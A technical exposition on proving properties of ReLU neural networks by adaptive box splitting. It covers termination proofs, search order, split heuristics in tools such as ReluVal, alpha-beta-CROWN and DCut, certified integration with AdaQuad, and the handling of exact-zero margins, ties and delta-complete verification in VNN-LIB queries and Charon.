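| [15/16, 1] | −1/16 | [15/16, 31/32] | 0 |
| [31/32, 1] | −1/32 | [31/32, 63/64] | 0 |
| [63/64, 1] | −1/64 | [63/64, 127/128] and [127/128, 1] | 0 and −1/128 |

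The last bound, −1/128, is about −0.0078, so it passes. The loop evaluates 17 boxes, splits 8 and ends with 9 leaves. A uniform grid with the width of the finest leaf, 2⁻⁷, has 256 boxes. Even a grid with spacing chosen for this problem needs 200 boxes, because the box that touches x = 1 passes only if it is at most 0.01 wide. Tightening the property to N(x) ≥ −0.005 adds one leaf to the adaptive proof but doubles the number of boxes in the grid.

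### Why halving ends when the margin is positive

The loop is certain to finish on this example, for a reason that applies to any network. Let m be a continuous margin that is positive everywhere on a box B with d inputs. Suppose the enclosure for each box K is at most C·w(K) wide, where w(K) is the length of K's longest edge and C is a constant, as is the case for plain intervals. If the loop always halves the longest edge, it ends with a proof.

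1. B is closed and bounded, so m has a smallest value μ on B, and μ > 0.
2. The enclosure [lo, hi] for K contains m(x) for any x in K, so hi ≥ μ. Its width is at most C·w(K), so lo ≥ μ − C·w(K). Every box with w(K) < μ/C therefore has lo > 0, and the loop does not split it.
3. Let W be the longest edge of B. At most d edges are longer than W/2, and each cut halves one of them, so after d cuts no edge is longer than W/2. After d·k cuts in a row, no edge is longer than W/2ᵏ.
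4. Choose k so that 2ᵏ > CW/μ. No branch of the splitting tree is then deeper than d·k, so the tree is finite.

In the example, μ = 0.01, W = 2 and C = 4, so CW/μ = 800 and k = 10. This allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, far more than the 9 the loop needs, because the proof treats every box as if its margin were as small as μ. If μ is zero, step 2 gives no usable width and the argument fails.

In their uniform-grid result, Wang and colleagues split each of the d input ranges into n parts, which gives nᵈ boxes. Their printed formula for the refined enclosure needs a small correction because it uses a single index, which covers only the n boxes along the diagonal. The union must cover all nᵈ boxes for the result to hold.

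The proof works as long as all the edges eventually become as short as we like along every branch, so not every cut has to halve the longest edge.

### Which box comes next

When the property is true, the order in which the loop takes the boxes usually does not change how many it visits. If the decision to split a box depends only on that box, the loop must eventually split every inconclusive box, so the proof above takes 17 boxes in any order. The order does affect memory use, the quality of the bound if time runs out, and the time needed to find a counterexample.

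A depth-first search keeps the waiting boxes on a stack and takes the newest. It needs little memory because each level of the current branch leaves at most one box waiting. A worst-bound-first search takes the box with the smallest lower bound. It may have to store many more boxes, but it always works on the box that determines the overall bound. In either search, the smallest lower bound among all waiting boxes and leaves is valid for the whole region at any moment, so an interrupted run still gives a certified bound.

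Depth-first search can run forever without finding a counterexample. Take the margin N(x) − ReLU(x − 1.5) on [0, 2], which should be nonnegative but equals −0.25 at x = 1.75. A depth-first search that takes the left half first goes into [0, 1] and keeps halving towards x = 1, where the margin is zero and plain interval arithmetic can never prove it nonnegative, so the search never returns to [1, 2]. Worst-bound-first search computes lower bounds of −1 for [0, 1] and −2.5 for [1, 2], so it splits [1, 2] next. The fifth box it evaluates is [1.5, 2], whose midpoint is the counterexample.

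Worst-bound-first search finds a counterexample whenever the smallest margin is a negative number −c, provided the cuts shrink every edge. The box that contains the minimum always has a lower bound of −c or less, so the box with the worst bound does too. Once that box is narrower than c/C, its whole enclosure lies below zero and its midpoint is a counterexample. Taking the oldest box first also works, because the search eventually reaches every box.

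These distinctions matter less on parallel hardware. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, takes boxes from a stack in large batches, splits the inconclusive ones, and puts both halves back. In a small problem, all the waiting boxes fit in one batch, so their order hardly matters. On ordinary processors, the difficulty is dividing the work evenly among threads. Wang and colleagues found that a few deep branches kept some of ReluVal's threads busy while most were idle, so they added a scheduler that moves parts of those branches to idle threads.

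Some properties involve several margins. If all of them must be positive, α,β-CROWN puts a separate task for each on the stack, so it splits boxes further only for the margins that need it. If at least one must be positive at each point, as in the ACAS Xu property about "clear of conflict", a box passes as soon as any margin has a positive lower bound. Different leaves can pass on different margins, so splitting helps even when every margin is negative somewhere.

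### Sampled points as upper bounds on the minimum

Every tested input x gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the minimum cannot exceed m(x). If L is the smallest lower bound among the boxes and U is the smallest margin among the tested points, the minimum lies in [L, U]. In the 17-box proof, the midpoint of the last leaf is 255/256, where N is 1/256, so the minimum of N lies between −0.0078 and 0.0039.

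A negative U refutes the property. If U is positive, no certificate can prove a margin larger than U. If the task is to compute the minimum to within a tolerance ε, the loop can discard every box with a lower bound above U − ε. Finding a good test point early then reduces the number of splits, an exception to the rule that order does not affect the number of boxes.

An attack finds better test points by following the gradient towards smaller margins. α,β-CROWN first runs projected gradient descent from many starting points, moving each point back into the box after every step. If this finds no counterexample, the tool tries a single bounding pass on the whole box before it starts to split. It then searches for counterexamples again on the smaller boxes.

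Attacks alone can miss many counterexamples. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known gradient method, on 40 false properties of the ACAS Xu networks. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40, while the attack found them for 24 when it started from 50 random inputs and for 6 when it started from 10. Those are few starting points by current standards, so the comparison is better evidence for combining the two methods than for how well a modern attack would do.

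### Which input to cut

With several inputs, the simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. This directly satisfies the conditions of the termination proof, but which edge is longest depends on the units. In ACAS Xu, one input is a distance ranging from 400 to 10,000 and another is an angle in radians, so the rule would cut the distance many times before it cut the angle. Normalising the inputs removes the difference in scale but does not show which input affects the output most.

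ReluVal scores each input j by multiplying its width wⱼ by the largest absolute value in its slope interval Gⱼ, then halves the box along the input with the highest score. The score does not depend on an input's units, because changing them multiplies the width and divides the slope by the same factor. Implementations should follow the formula in the paper's text, because the printed pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the slope interval without taking an absolute value. The pseudocode would rank an input last if the output falls steeply as that input increases.

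The rule reduced the average depth of ReluVal's splitting tree by 10.85 percent and its running time by up to 96 percent, compared with cutting the inputs in turn. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes in a full tree doubles with every level.

α,β-CROWN has a similar rule, which Li and colleagues call smart branching. The bounding pass has already produced a linear lower bound aᵀx + b for the margin, and the tool cuts the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the range of input i. This costs almost nothing extra. PyRAT uses a heuristic called ReCIPH, short for "relational coefficients for input partitioning heuristic". As the name indicates, it also takes its scores from coefficients that relate the network's values to its inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, group ReCIPH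 with ReluVal among the methods that cut one input at a time.

These scores measure how much the margin, or a bound on it, varies along an edge. This can differ from how much a cut will tighten the enclosure, which is what we want to know. An example is the margin 3x + N(y) + 0.6 for x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1], bounded with plain intervals. ReluVal's rule gives x a score of 3·1 = 3 and y a score of 1·2 = 2, so it cuts x first. But the bounds on 3x are already exact, and all the looseness comes from N(y). The half with small x keeps the old lower bound of −1.4, while cutting y would have raised the worst lower bound to −0.4. The rule ends up with five leaves, although cutting only y needs three.

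A verifier can avoid this mistake by trying every cut. It bounds both halves for each of the d inputs and keeps the cut that most raises the worse of the two bounds. This takes 2d enclosures per split, or ten for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, though the verifier would need the two for the chosen cut anyway. For an image with thousands of pixels, this method takes far too much computation.

Smart branching can also fail completely. Take the margin

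m(x, y) = |x + ½| + |x − ½| − |x| + y, for x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 1],

where each absolute value |t| is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The smallest margin is ½. CROWN's linear lower bound on this box is m ≥ y, because all the terms in x cancel, and no choice of slopes for the lower lines gives a larger minimum. The score of x is therefore 0 and the score of y is 1, so the rule cuts y. On the piece next to y = 0 the bound is still y and its minimum is still 0, so the rule cuts y again, and this never ends. A single cut at x = 0 would have proved a bound of ½ on both sides.

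Li and colleagues say they often prefer smart branching in practice but that it does not guarantee improvements. An easy safeguard is to cut the longest edge at every tenth level, for example, which makes all the edges shrink and restores the termination proof.

ReluVal's rule does not get stuck on this margin. Its slope interval for x is [−3, 3], so x has a score of 6 and the first cut is at x = 0. More generally, each neuron in a ReLU network contributes 0, 1 or [0, 1], so the network's slope intervals can take only finitely many values. The score of an input that the rule never cuts therefore stays above some fixed positive number, unless its slope interval becomes exactly zero. The scores of the inputs that the rule does cut shrink towards zero. An input with zero slope has no effect on the output in that box, so the verifier can fix it at any value.

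### Dropping inputs by monotonicity

The margin is monotone in any input whose slope interval Gⱼ keeps one sign, so a verifier can fix that input at the endpoint where the margin is smallest. This is lⱼ if Gⱼ contains no negative number and uⱼ if it contains no positive number. The resulting box has one fewer input to split, and a lower bound on the margin over it also holds for the original box.

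In the margin 3x + N(y) + 0.6, the slope in x is 3, so we set x = 0 and split only in y. Three leaves are then enough whichever rule we use. The reduction is larger for the example network. After one cut at 0, its slope is 1 on [−1, 0] and −1 on [0, 1]. The smallest values on these intervals are N(−1) = 0 and N(1) = 0, so the proof of N(x) ≥ −0.01 takes 3 boxes instead of 17.

ReluVal keeps both endpoints of a monotone input's interval because the outputs it checks may have both lower and upper limits. One endpoint is enough for a margin with only a lower limit. Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller gain than in these examples. Using monotonicity shortened the average running time by 17 percent and reduced the average depth by only half a percent. Slope intervals on large boxes usually contain both positive and negative values, so the monotonicity test mostly succeeds on boxes that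 are already small.

### Where to cut, and in which direction

Most tools split each box at its midpoint. For the example network with plain intervals, this is close to the best choice. If we start from the left and make each leaf as wide as the bound allows, the first leaf is [−1, 0.005] and the proof of N(x) ≥ −0.01 takes 8 leaves, one fewer than halving needs.

The position of the cut matters more when the enclosure is exact on both sides of a kink, as with symbolic intervals on the example network. On [−1, 1] the midpoint is the kink, but on [−1, 0.5] repeated halving never cuts at 0, so some box always has the kink inside it. A single cut at 0 makes the enclosure exact on both pieces. For a network with one input, the kink of a first-layer neuron with weight w and bias b is at −b/w.

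With several inputs, the kink of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane, which is usually not parallel to any axis. Hjort and Rezine use such hyperplanes as cuts in a tool called DCut. They illustrate the method with a network that computes

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), for x and y in [0, 1],

and the property that the output is at most 1. Linear bounds on the whole square give [0, 3/2]. The neuron with input y − x changes sign along the diagonal, so an axis-parallel cut always leaves some piece in which it is unstable. If x lies in [1 − 2⁻ⁿ, 1] and y in [0, 1], the upper bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The example is a little unfair to axis-parallel cuts, because the output can equal 1 and the smallest margin is therefore exactly zero. If the limit were 1.01, this strip would pass at n = 7.

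DCut instead cuts along the diagonal, in these steps:

1. A symbolic pass computes linear bounds in x and y for each neuron. For the unstable neuron, both bounds are y − x.
2. The tool splits the square into the part with y − x ≥ 0 and the part with y − x ≤ 0, so the neuron is stable in each.
3. It rotates the coordinates so that one new axis runs along y − x, and a linear program computes the range of each new coordinate. The part with y ≥ x becomes a box in the new coordinates. This box is larger than the triangle it must cover, and the bound on it is still 3/2.
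4. The tool returns to the original coordinates but keeps the fact that the neuron is active. The output is now x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. In the other part the neuron is inactive and the output is x, which is also at most 1.

One cut proves the property. Deeper in a network, the lower and upper linear bounds on a neuron's input differ, so DCut may need a third piece where the lower bound is at most zero and the upper bound is at least zero. The neuron can remain unstable in that piece. Hjort and Rezine prove that their procedure is sound but say it may not terminate.

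On the ACAS Xu benchmark, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53 percent of the instances. On one instance, DCut needed 64 subproblems and ReluVal needed 33,000. On another, DCut needed 17,532 and ReluVal needed 621,592. Part of this reduction may come from DCut's bounds rather than its choice of splits, because it uses the tighter linear relaxation of Neurify, a successor of ReluVal.

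DCut was nevertheless faster in only 11.58 percent of the instances, because it solves linear programs for every cut. These programs contain only the network inputs and the cuts made so far, so the time needed to solve them does not grow with the number of neurons. DCut's relative speed might therefore be better on larger networks with few inputs, but the published experiments cover only ACAS Xu. Its leaves are also harder to check than boxes, since a checker must confirm the linear programs as well as the bounds.

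### Goals that need a total over all boxes

An algorithm that only has to prove the sign of an output can discard a box as soon as the box's bound establishes that sign. Other goals need a contribution from every box, so different boxes are worth splitting.

Splitting can also map where a property fails. Users can set ReluVal to continue after it finds a counterexample and to split until the pieces are very small. For one ACAS Xu property, in which a distance ranged from 400 to 10,000, Wang and colleagues obtained 163,915 pieces proved safe and 98,229 with a counterexample. They found that the network meets the property at distances up to 6,402.36.

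If the inputs have a known probability distribution, such a map also bounds the probability that the property holds. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes where the margin is proved positive, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it is proved negative. The gap between them is the total probability of the undecided boxes, so it makes sense to split the most probable of these. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed probability bounds this way, by adding up bounds over a partition.

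Integrals need more work, because even a box with an exact enclosure contributes an error. AdaQuad, the method of Gründler and colleagues, computes certified bounds on the integral of a function f over a region. If F(K) is the enclosure of f on a box K, the integral over K lies in F(K)·vol(K), where vol(K) is the volume of the box. The uncertainty is therefore at most

η_K = w(F(K))·vol(K),

where w(F(K)) is the width of the enclosure, and the total error η is at most the sum of η_K over all boxes.

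In each round AdaQuad marks boxes in order of decreasing error until they carry at least a fixed share θ of the total. This rule, called Dörfler marking, comes from the finite element method for differential equations. AdaQuad then cuts each marked box into pieces whose errors add up to at most ρ times the old error, for a fixed ρ below 1. If the marked boxes carry an error M ≥ θη, the new total is at most

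η − M + ρM = η − (1 − ρ)M ≤ (1 − θ(1 − ρ))η.

Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most q = 1 − θ(1 − ρ). With θ = ρ = ½, q is ¾, so eight rounds reduce the error by a factor of about ten or more.

The integral of the example network over [−1, 1] is 1. With plain intervals, one box gives 2·[−2, 2] = [−4, 4], an error of 8. Cutting at 0 gives [0, 1] for the left box and [−1, 2] for the right, so the total is [−1, 3] and the error is 4. The right box contributes 3 of that error, and with θ = ½, AdaQuad marks only that box. Halving it gives a total of [−0.25, 2.25] and an error of 2.5. The left box, [−1, 0], now has the largest error, 1, so AdaQuad marks it in the next round, even though the bounds on the network's output there are already exact. The proof of N(x) ≥ −0.01 needed only one evaluation of that box.

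Halving does not always reduce the error by a fixed factor. If f has one narrow peak of the same height in each half of a box, the exact range on each half is as wide as on the whole, so the first cut does not reduce the error. To guarantee the factor ρ, AdaQuad uses a known constant C for which w(F(K)) ≤ C·w(K). It cuts the box into enough equal pieces that no edge is longer than ρ·w(F(K))/C. The general version also allows enclosures that shrink like a smaller power of w(K). If C is larger than necessary, AdaQuad may cut the box into too many pieces. For the example network on [0, 1], C = 4 and ρ = ½ lead to three pieces, although two are enough to halve the error.

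Gründler and colleagues show that a ReLU network is linear on a box if the same neurons are active at all its corners. The network's integral over the box is then its value at the centre times the box's volume, so AdaQuad can set the error of that box to zero. The test can miss boxes on which the network is linear, such as [0, 1] for the example network, where ReLU(x) is zero at one corner and positive at the other.

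The main application is to norms, which measure the size of a function by integrating a power p of its absolute value. Sobolev norms also include the derivatives. If the integral of the p-th power is known to within η, the norm is known to within η^(1/p). For p = 2, one more correct digit therefore requires making η 100 times smaller.

Gründler and colleagues tested AdaQuad on small networks with either three hidden layers of 32 neurons or one of 200. For networks with one input, they averaged over 100 random initialisations, before and after training them to fit a narrow peak. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank geometrically in both cases. For the Sobolev norms of the trained networks, the gap was initially about ten times larger with the deep design. They also trained networks with two inputs on a smooth disc. For the deep one, AdaQuad concentrated its boxes on the rim, where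 the function changes quickly. In a last experiment, they bounded how far a trained network was from solving a differential equation on a square.

The convergence theorem does not cover the runs on the Sobolev norms and the differential equation. In those runs, AdaQuad halved every edge of each marked box, because the available estimates of C would have produced too many pieces. The bounds remain valid however the boxes are cut. The measured errors also fell at a roughly constant rate, but the theorem does not guarantee that rate for these runs, and it was observed only on networks with one or two inputs.

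## Handling exact zeros in the property and in the neurons

The proof that halving terminates requires the smallest margin to be above zero, but for many true properties it is exactly zero. The example network satisfies N(x) ≥ 0 on [−1, 1], but its smallest margin is 0 because N equals 0 at both ends of the box. An exact zero is a margin or neuron input that equals zero at some point, so a small error can make it positive or negative. Exact zeros can make a property false just because of how it is worded, keep the loop from finishing, or cause a division by zero in the bounding step.

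### Strict and non-strict properties

The claims m(x) ≥ 0 and m(x) > 0 differ only at points where the margin is zero. If the margin is one output minus another, the two outputs tie at these points. For the example network, N(x) ≥ 0 holds on all of [−1, 1], but N(x) > 0 fails at x = 1, where N(1) = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Tighter bounds or finer subdivision therefore cannot prove the strict claim on this interval.

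The tests in the loop have to match the wording of the claim:

| Claim on the box | A leaf passes if | A counterexample has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m(x) > 0 | lo > 0 | m(x) ≤ 0 |
| m(x) ≥ 0 | lo ≥ 0 | m(x) < 0 |

Using lo ≥ 0 for a strict claim is unsound. On [−1, 0] the plain enclosure of N is [0, 1], so this test would accept the false claim that N is positive there, although N(−1) = 0. Using lo > 0 for a non-strict claim is sound but can prevent a proof. The boxes next to x = −1 have exact enclosures with a lower end of 0, so they would never pass.

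Published definitions differ on whether a tie between class scores satisfies the property. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) assign an input to a class only if that class scores strictly higher than every other, so their verifier, Charon, treats a tie as a counterexample. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, also require the smallest margin to be greater than 0. Boetius and colleagues require only a nonnegative margin, so they accept a tie.

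The right version depends on how the software breaks ties. If it selects the highest score and gives ties to the label with the lowest index, it selects label i exactly when yᵢ > yⱼ for every j < i and yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every j > i. If the tie-breaking rule is unknown, the strict claim is the safe choice because it rules out ties.

The edge of the input region can matter in the same way. Li, Xie and Li define the perturbed inputs as those less than ε from the original, which excludes the boundary. On the open interval (−1, 1), the claim N(x) > 0 is true even though N gets arbitrarily close to 0. A verifier working on the closed box [−1, 1] would refute the claim with x = 1, which is not in the open interval.

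### How a query treats a tie

Most verifiers read the property from a file in VNN-LIB, a query language that the annual competition also uses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal syntax and semantics. A query declares the inputs and outputs of one or more networks and lists assertions that describe a counterexample. The query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

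After a line with the version number, the query for N(x) ≥ 0 on [−1, 1] looks like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

No input satisfies all three assertions, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If we replace `<` with `<=` in the last line, the query tests the strict claim instead of the non-strict one and is satisfiable, with x = 1 as a solution.

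Roy and colleagues open with a small query in the older version of the language that asserts `(<= Y0 Y1)`. Equal outputs satisfy this assertion, so a tie counts as a violation and the property under test is Y0 > Y1. An engineer who considers ties harmless should assert `(< Y0 Y1)` instead.

The language has "and" and "or" but no "not", so whoever writes the query must negate the property by hand. The claim that output 0 exceeds outputs 1 and 2 becomes

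```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

Both the connective and the comparisons change. If the author writes `<` here by mistake, an "unsatisfiable" result proves only that output 0 is never below the others.

Roy and colleagues leave the exact meaning of each comparison to a "network theory", their term for a formal description of the model format and its arithmetic. For outputs of type float32, `<=` compares 32-bit floating-point numbers. The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and anyone who uses it accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as executed.

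The choice of arithmetic can determine whether a network's output is ever exactly zero. Take a network that computes |3x − 1| for x in [0, 1], and the claim that its output is always positive. Over the real numbers, the claim is false because the output is zero at x = 1/3, and only there. No 32-bit floating-point number equals 1/3, but at the closest one, 3x rounds to exactly 1. A processor that rounds the product before subtracting therefore returns 0, and the claim is still false. A processor that rounds only once, after the subtraction, returns about 3 × 10⁻⁸ there, and the claim is true.

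### Ties over a whole region

Some networks apply a ReLU to their outputs as well as to their hidden neurons. Two outputs can then tie over a whole region because the ReLU sets both to zero. If a network outputs Y₀ = ReLU(x) and Y₁ = ReLU(x − 1), two of the hidden neurons of the example network, then both outputs are 0 on [−1, 0].

The claim Y₀ ≥ Y₁ is true on [−1, 1], and one plain interval pass proves it, because Y₀ lies in [0, 1] and Y₁ in [0, 0]. The claim Y₀ > Y₁ fails on half of the box, where the two outputs are equal. Random sampling would find such a tie almost at once, but it would practically never hit an isolated tie like the one at x = 1 in the example network.

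Let a and b be the values of the two outputs before the last ReLU. Then

- ReLU(a) > ReLU(b) exactly when a > b and a > 0,
- ReLU(a) ≥ ReLU(b) exactly when a ≥ b or b ≤ 0.

A network with a final ReLU has a strict winner only where the winning score is positive before the ReLU. If a verifier reports many counterexamples with a margin of exactly 0, it makes sense to check first whether the final ReLU set both scores to zero. In VNN-LIB 2.0, an engineer can name hidden values with `declare-hidden` and state the property in terms of the pre-ReLU scores a and b. The proof applies to the deployed classifier only if the software also compares a and b. Otherwise the software still has to break ties between two zeros.

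### Why halving never ends at a zero margin

When the smallest margin is exactly zero, a non-strict claim is true but plain intervals may never prove it. For the example network, take the box [1 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1] for any k ≥ 0. The neuron ReLU(x+1) lies in [2 − 2⁻ᵏ, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [1 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1], and ReLU(x−1) is 0. The enclosure of N is

[2 − 2⁻ᵏ − 2, 2 − 2(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)] = [−2⁻ᵏ, 2·2⁻ᵏ],

while the true range is [0, 2⁻ᵏ].

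The lower bound is negative, so the box does not pass. N is never negative, so there is no counterexample either, and the loop cuts the box in half. The left half has a lower bound of exactly 0 and passes. The right half is the same kind of box with k + 1 in place of k, so one box always remains, however long the loop runs.

A run interrupted after evaluating 2k + 3 boxes has still proved that N ≥ 0 on [−1, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ] and that N ≥ −2⁻ᵏ on the remaining piece.

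The strict claim N(x) > 0 can also keep the loop running forever, even though the claim is false. The midpoint of [1 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1] is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, where N equals 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is positive at every depth. A loop that tests only midpoints therefore finds smaller and smaller margins but never a counterexample. Testing the endpoints of the first box would have found the counterexample x = 1. A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, which is too many to test if d is large, but the best candidate is usually the corner where the linear lower bound is smallest, which the bounding step has already computed.

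Boetius and colleagues exclude exact zeros when they prove that their method for probabilities is complete. If a number equals 0, bounds that converge to it may never prove that it is at least 0, because the lower bound may approach 0 from below without reaching it.

### Changing the claim by a small amount

The simplest remedy is to weaken the claim to N(x) ≥ −δ for a small positive δ. The smallest margin of the new claim is δ, so the termination proof applies. The last box passes once 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ. For δ = 0.01 this happens at k = 7, which gives the 17 boxes of the earlier proof. For δ = 10⁻⁶ it happens at k = 20, after 43 boxes.

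The certificate must be limited to the weaker claim, because the leaves prove nothing stronger. A network equal to N(x) − δ/2 also satisfies the weaker claim, and its output is negative near both ends of the box. An error of 10⁻⁶ in a steering angle is harmless, but some proofs need the exact sign, for example when a function must be zero at a known equilibrium of a controlled system.

Boetius and colleagues suggest the opposite change, tightening the claim to m(x) ≥ ε for a small positive ε. They call the exclusion of exact zeros only mildly restrictive because this option exists. Tightening also lets the loop finish, but it can change the answer. For example, the original claim N(x) ≥ 0 is true, but the tightened claim N(x) ≥ 0.01 is false at x = 1, so the verifier ends with a counterexample. A proof of the tightened claim does imply the original one, so tightening suits a designer who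 wants some slack and can retrain the network if the proof fails.

### δ-complete verdicts

Another remedy leaves the claim unchanged and relaxes the definition of a counterexample. Anderson and colleagues brought this approach to neural network verification in 2019 with Charon. They took the idea from work on satisfiability over the real numbers, where, if a δ-complete solver answers "satisfiable", the formula either has a solution or would have one if its numerical terms changed by at most δ.

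Charon processes a region in three steps:

1. A gradient search looks for the point x* in the region with the smallest margin. If the margin at x* is at most 0, Charon returns x* as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise it tries to prove the property on the region with intervals or zonotopes, or with a set of several of them.
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on both parts.

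In Charon, a learned policy chooses the type of bound and where to cut. The developers trained the policy on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network, then tested Charon on 602 problems with seven image classifiers. They report that Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

Anderson and colleagues point out that this version may run forever. A gradient search can stop at a local minimum and miss a counterexample, even in a very small region. If the search always found the global minimum, the loop would finish, but then the search alone would decide every property.

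Their solution is to change one comparison. Charon returns x* if its margin is at most δ, for a chosen δ > 0. They call such a point a δ-counterexample. The theorem states that this version always terminates, and that it either proves the property or returns a δ-counterexample. It assumes a starting region of finite diameter, where the diameter is the largest distance between two points in a set, and two further conditions:

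- There is a number λ < 1 such that every cut produces two parts whose diameters are less than λ times the diameter of the region they came from.
- There is a constant K such that the enclosure of the outputs has a diameter of less than K times that of the region.

After k cuts the region's diameter is less than λᵏ times the original, so at some depth the enclosure's diameter falls below δ/2. Suppose the search returns a point x* with a margin above δ at that depth. Every output vector in the enclosure differs from the one at x* by less than δ/2 in each entry. The margin is a difference of two entries, so it falls by less than δ from its value at x* and remains positive. The region therefore passes, and no branch goes deeper.

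Intervals and zonotopes satisfy the condition on K. Halving the longest edge satisfies the condition on λ. With d inputs, each cut multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4d)), which is about 0.92 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Never placing a cut on the boundary of the region is not enough, although Anderson and colleagues say that it makes the condition easy to enforce. If we halve a unit square along the same input k times, the diameter is √(1 + 4⁻ᵏ), which never drops below 1, so no single λ works for all the cuts.

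A δ-complete method is still sound. If Charon returns "verified", the strict claim holds in exact arithmetic, with no allowance for δ. Only the negative answer is weaker, because the returned point may satisfy the property. Li, Xie and Li call a method complete only if "not verified" guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so by their definition a δ-complete method is incomplete.

For the claim N(x) ≥ 0 with δ = 0.01, a δ-complete method can return x = 1, where the margin is 0. This is correct under the definition, but the user still does not know whether the claim is true. The method can also return such a point when the margin is positive everywhere. For example, N(x) + 0.005 has a minimum of 0.005, so the method may return x = 1 if δ = 0.01, but it must find a proof if δ = 0.001. False alarms of this kind, which Anderson and colleagues describe as pathological, can occur whenever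 the smallest margin lies between 0 and δ.

δ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs. Multiplying a classifier's last layer by 1,000 leaves all its decisions unchanged but multiplies every margin by 1,000. A user should therefore compare δ with the network's typical margins before interpreting a δ-counterexample.

### Bounds that are exact on stable boxes

The verifier can prove N(x) ≥ 0 without δ if it uses a tighter bound, such as symbolic intervals. On [0, 1] all three neurons are stable, so symbolic intervals give exactly 1 − x, which has a minimum of 0 on that box. On [−1, 0] they give x + 1, which also has a minimum of 0. The proof takes three boxes, [−1, 1] and its two halves.

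This works because a ReLU network is affine on any box where all its neurons are stable, and an affine function has its minimum over a box at a corner. In this example, the mean-value form and CROWN's linear bounds both give a lower bound of 0 on the whole of [−1, 1], so they prove the claim without splitting.

A tight bound does not always reach the exact zero while a neuron is unstable. The claim N(x) ≤ 1 is also true, with equality at x = 0. Repeatedly halving the box [−1, 0.5] never cuts it at 0, so at every depth some box [l, u] has l < 0 < u. On that box, the linear upper bound is 1 + (1 − 2a)x, where a is the slope of the lower line for ReLU(x). CROWN's area rule sets a to 0 or 1, so the maximum of this bound is 1 + u or 1 + |l|, which is always above 1. With a = 1/2, the bound is exactly 1 and proves the claim without any splitting. A tool that searches for the slope numerically may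 stop close to 1/2, which leaves its bound slightly above 1.

Cutting at the kink solves this problem for a network with one input. With more inputs, the kink may run diagonally, as in Hjort and Rezine's max(x, y) example, and axis-parallel cuts are not enough. Neuron splitting still works because it divides the region along the kink. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and it is affine on the inputs that produce each combination. A linear program solved in exact arithmetic finds the exact minimum for each combination, so the procedure ends even if the smallest margin is zero. In practice, there can be far too many combinations to check.

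### Evaluating the minimising corner exactly

The sign of a zero margin is very sensitive to rounding, but the sign of a slope usually is not. A verifier can therefore use ordinary interval bounds to find where the minimum is and exact arithmetic only to evaluate the network there:

1. Compute slope intervals on the box. If each one keeps a single sign, they determine a corner at which the margin is smallest.
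2. Read the weights, the biases and the coordinates of the corner as fractions. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.
3. Evaluate the network at the corner with exact fractions and compare the result with 0.

On [0, 1] the slope of N is −1, so N is smallest at the corner x = 1. Exact evaluation gives N(1) = 2 − 2·1 + 0 = 0, which proves that N ≥ 0 on the box and that N > 0 fails at x = 1.

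The fractions gain digits with every layer, but the verifier needs only one such evaluation for each leaf with a doubtful sign. The method works for ReLU networks because they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. The tanh or sigmoid of a fraction is generally not a fraction, so networks that use these functions cannot be evaluated exactly this way.

The result applies to the weights as stored. Three decimal weights that a designer intended to cancel may leave a remainder of about 10⁻¹⁷ when stored in binary. If that remainder is negative, the non-strict claim is false for the stored network, and exact arithmetic will show this.

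### Neuron inputs of exactly zero

A neuron's input can have a bound of exactly zero even if the margin is large, and this happens often in the example network. On [−1, 1], the input x + 1 has lower bound 0 and the input x − 1 has upper bound 0. Cutting the interval at 0 gives the input x a bound of 0 on both halves.

A verifier has to determine whether a neuron with input interval [l, u] is stable. The non-strict test classifies the neuron as active if l ≥ 0 and inactive if u ≤ 0. The strict test classifies it as active if l > 0, inactive if u < 0, and unstable otherwise.

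| Input interval | Non-strict test | Strict test | Slope u/(u − l) of the upper line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l = 0 < u | active | unstable | 1 |
| l < 0 = u | inactive | unstable | 0 |
| l = u = 0 | both apply | unstable | 0/0 |

The non-strict test is sound for output values. If l = 0, then every input y is at least 0, so ReLU(y) = y on the whole interval. If u = 0, then ReLU(y) = 0 on the whole interval. When l and u are both 0, the two rules give the same output, 0.

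*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) counts a ReLU as stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 and applies no relaxation to it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses the same test. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses its upper line only for neurons with l < 0 < u.

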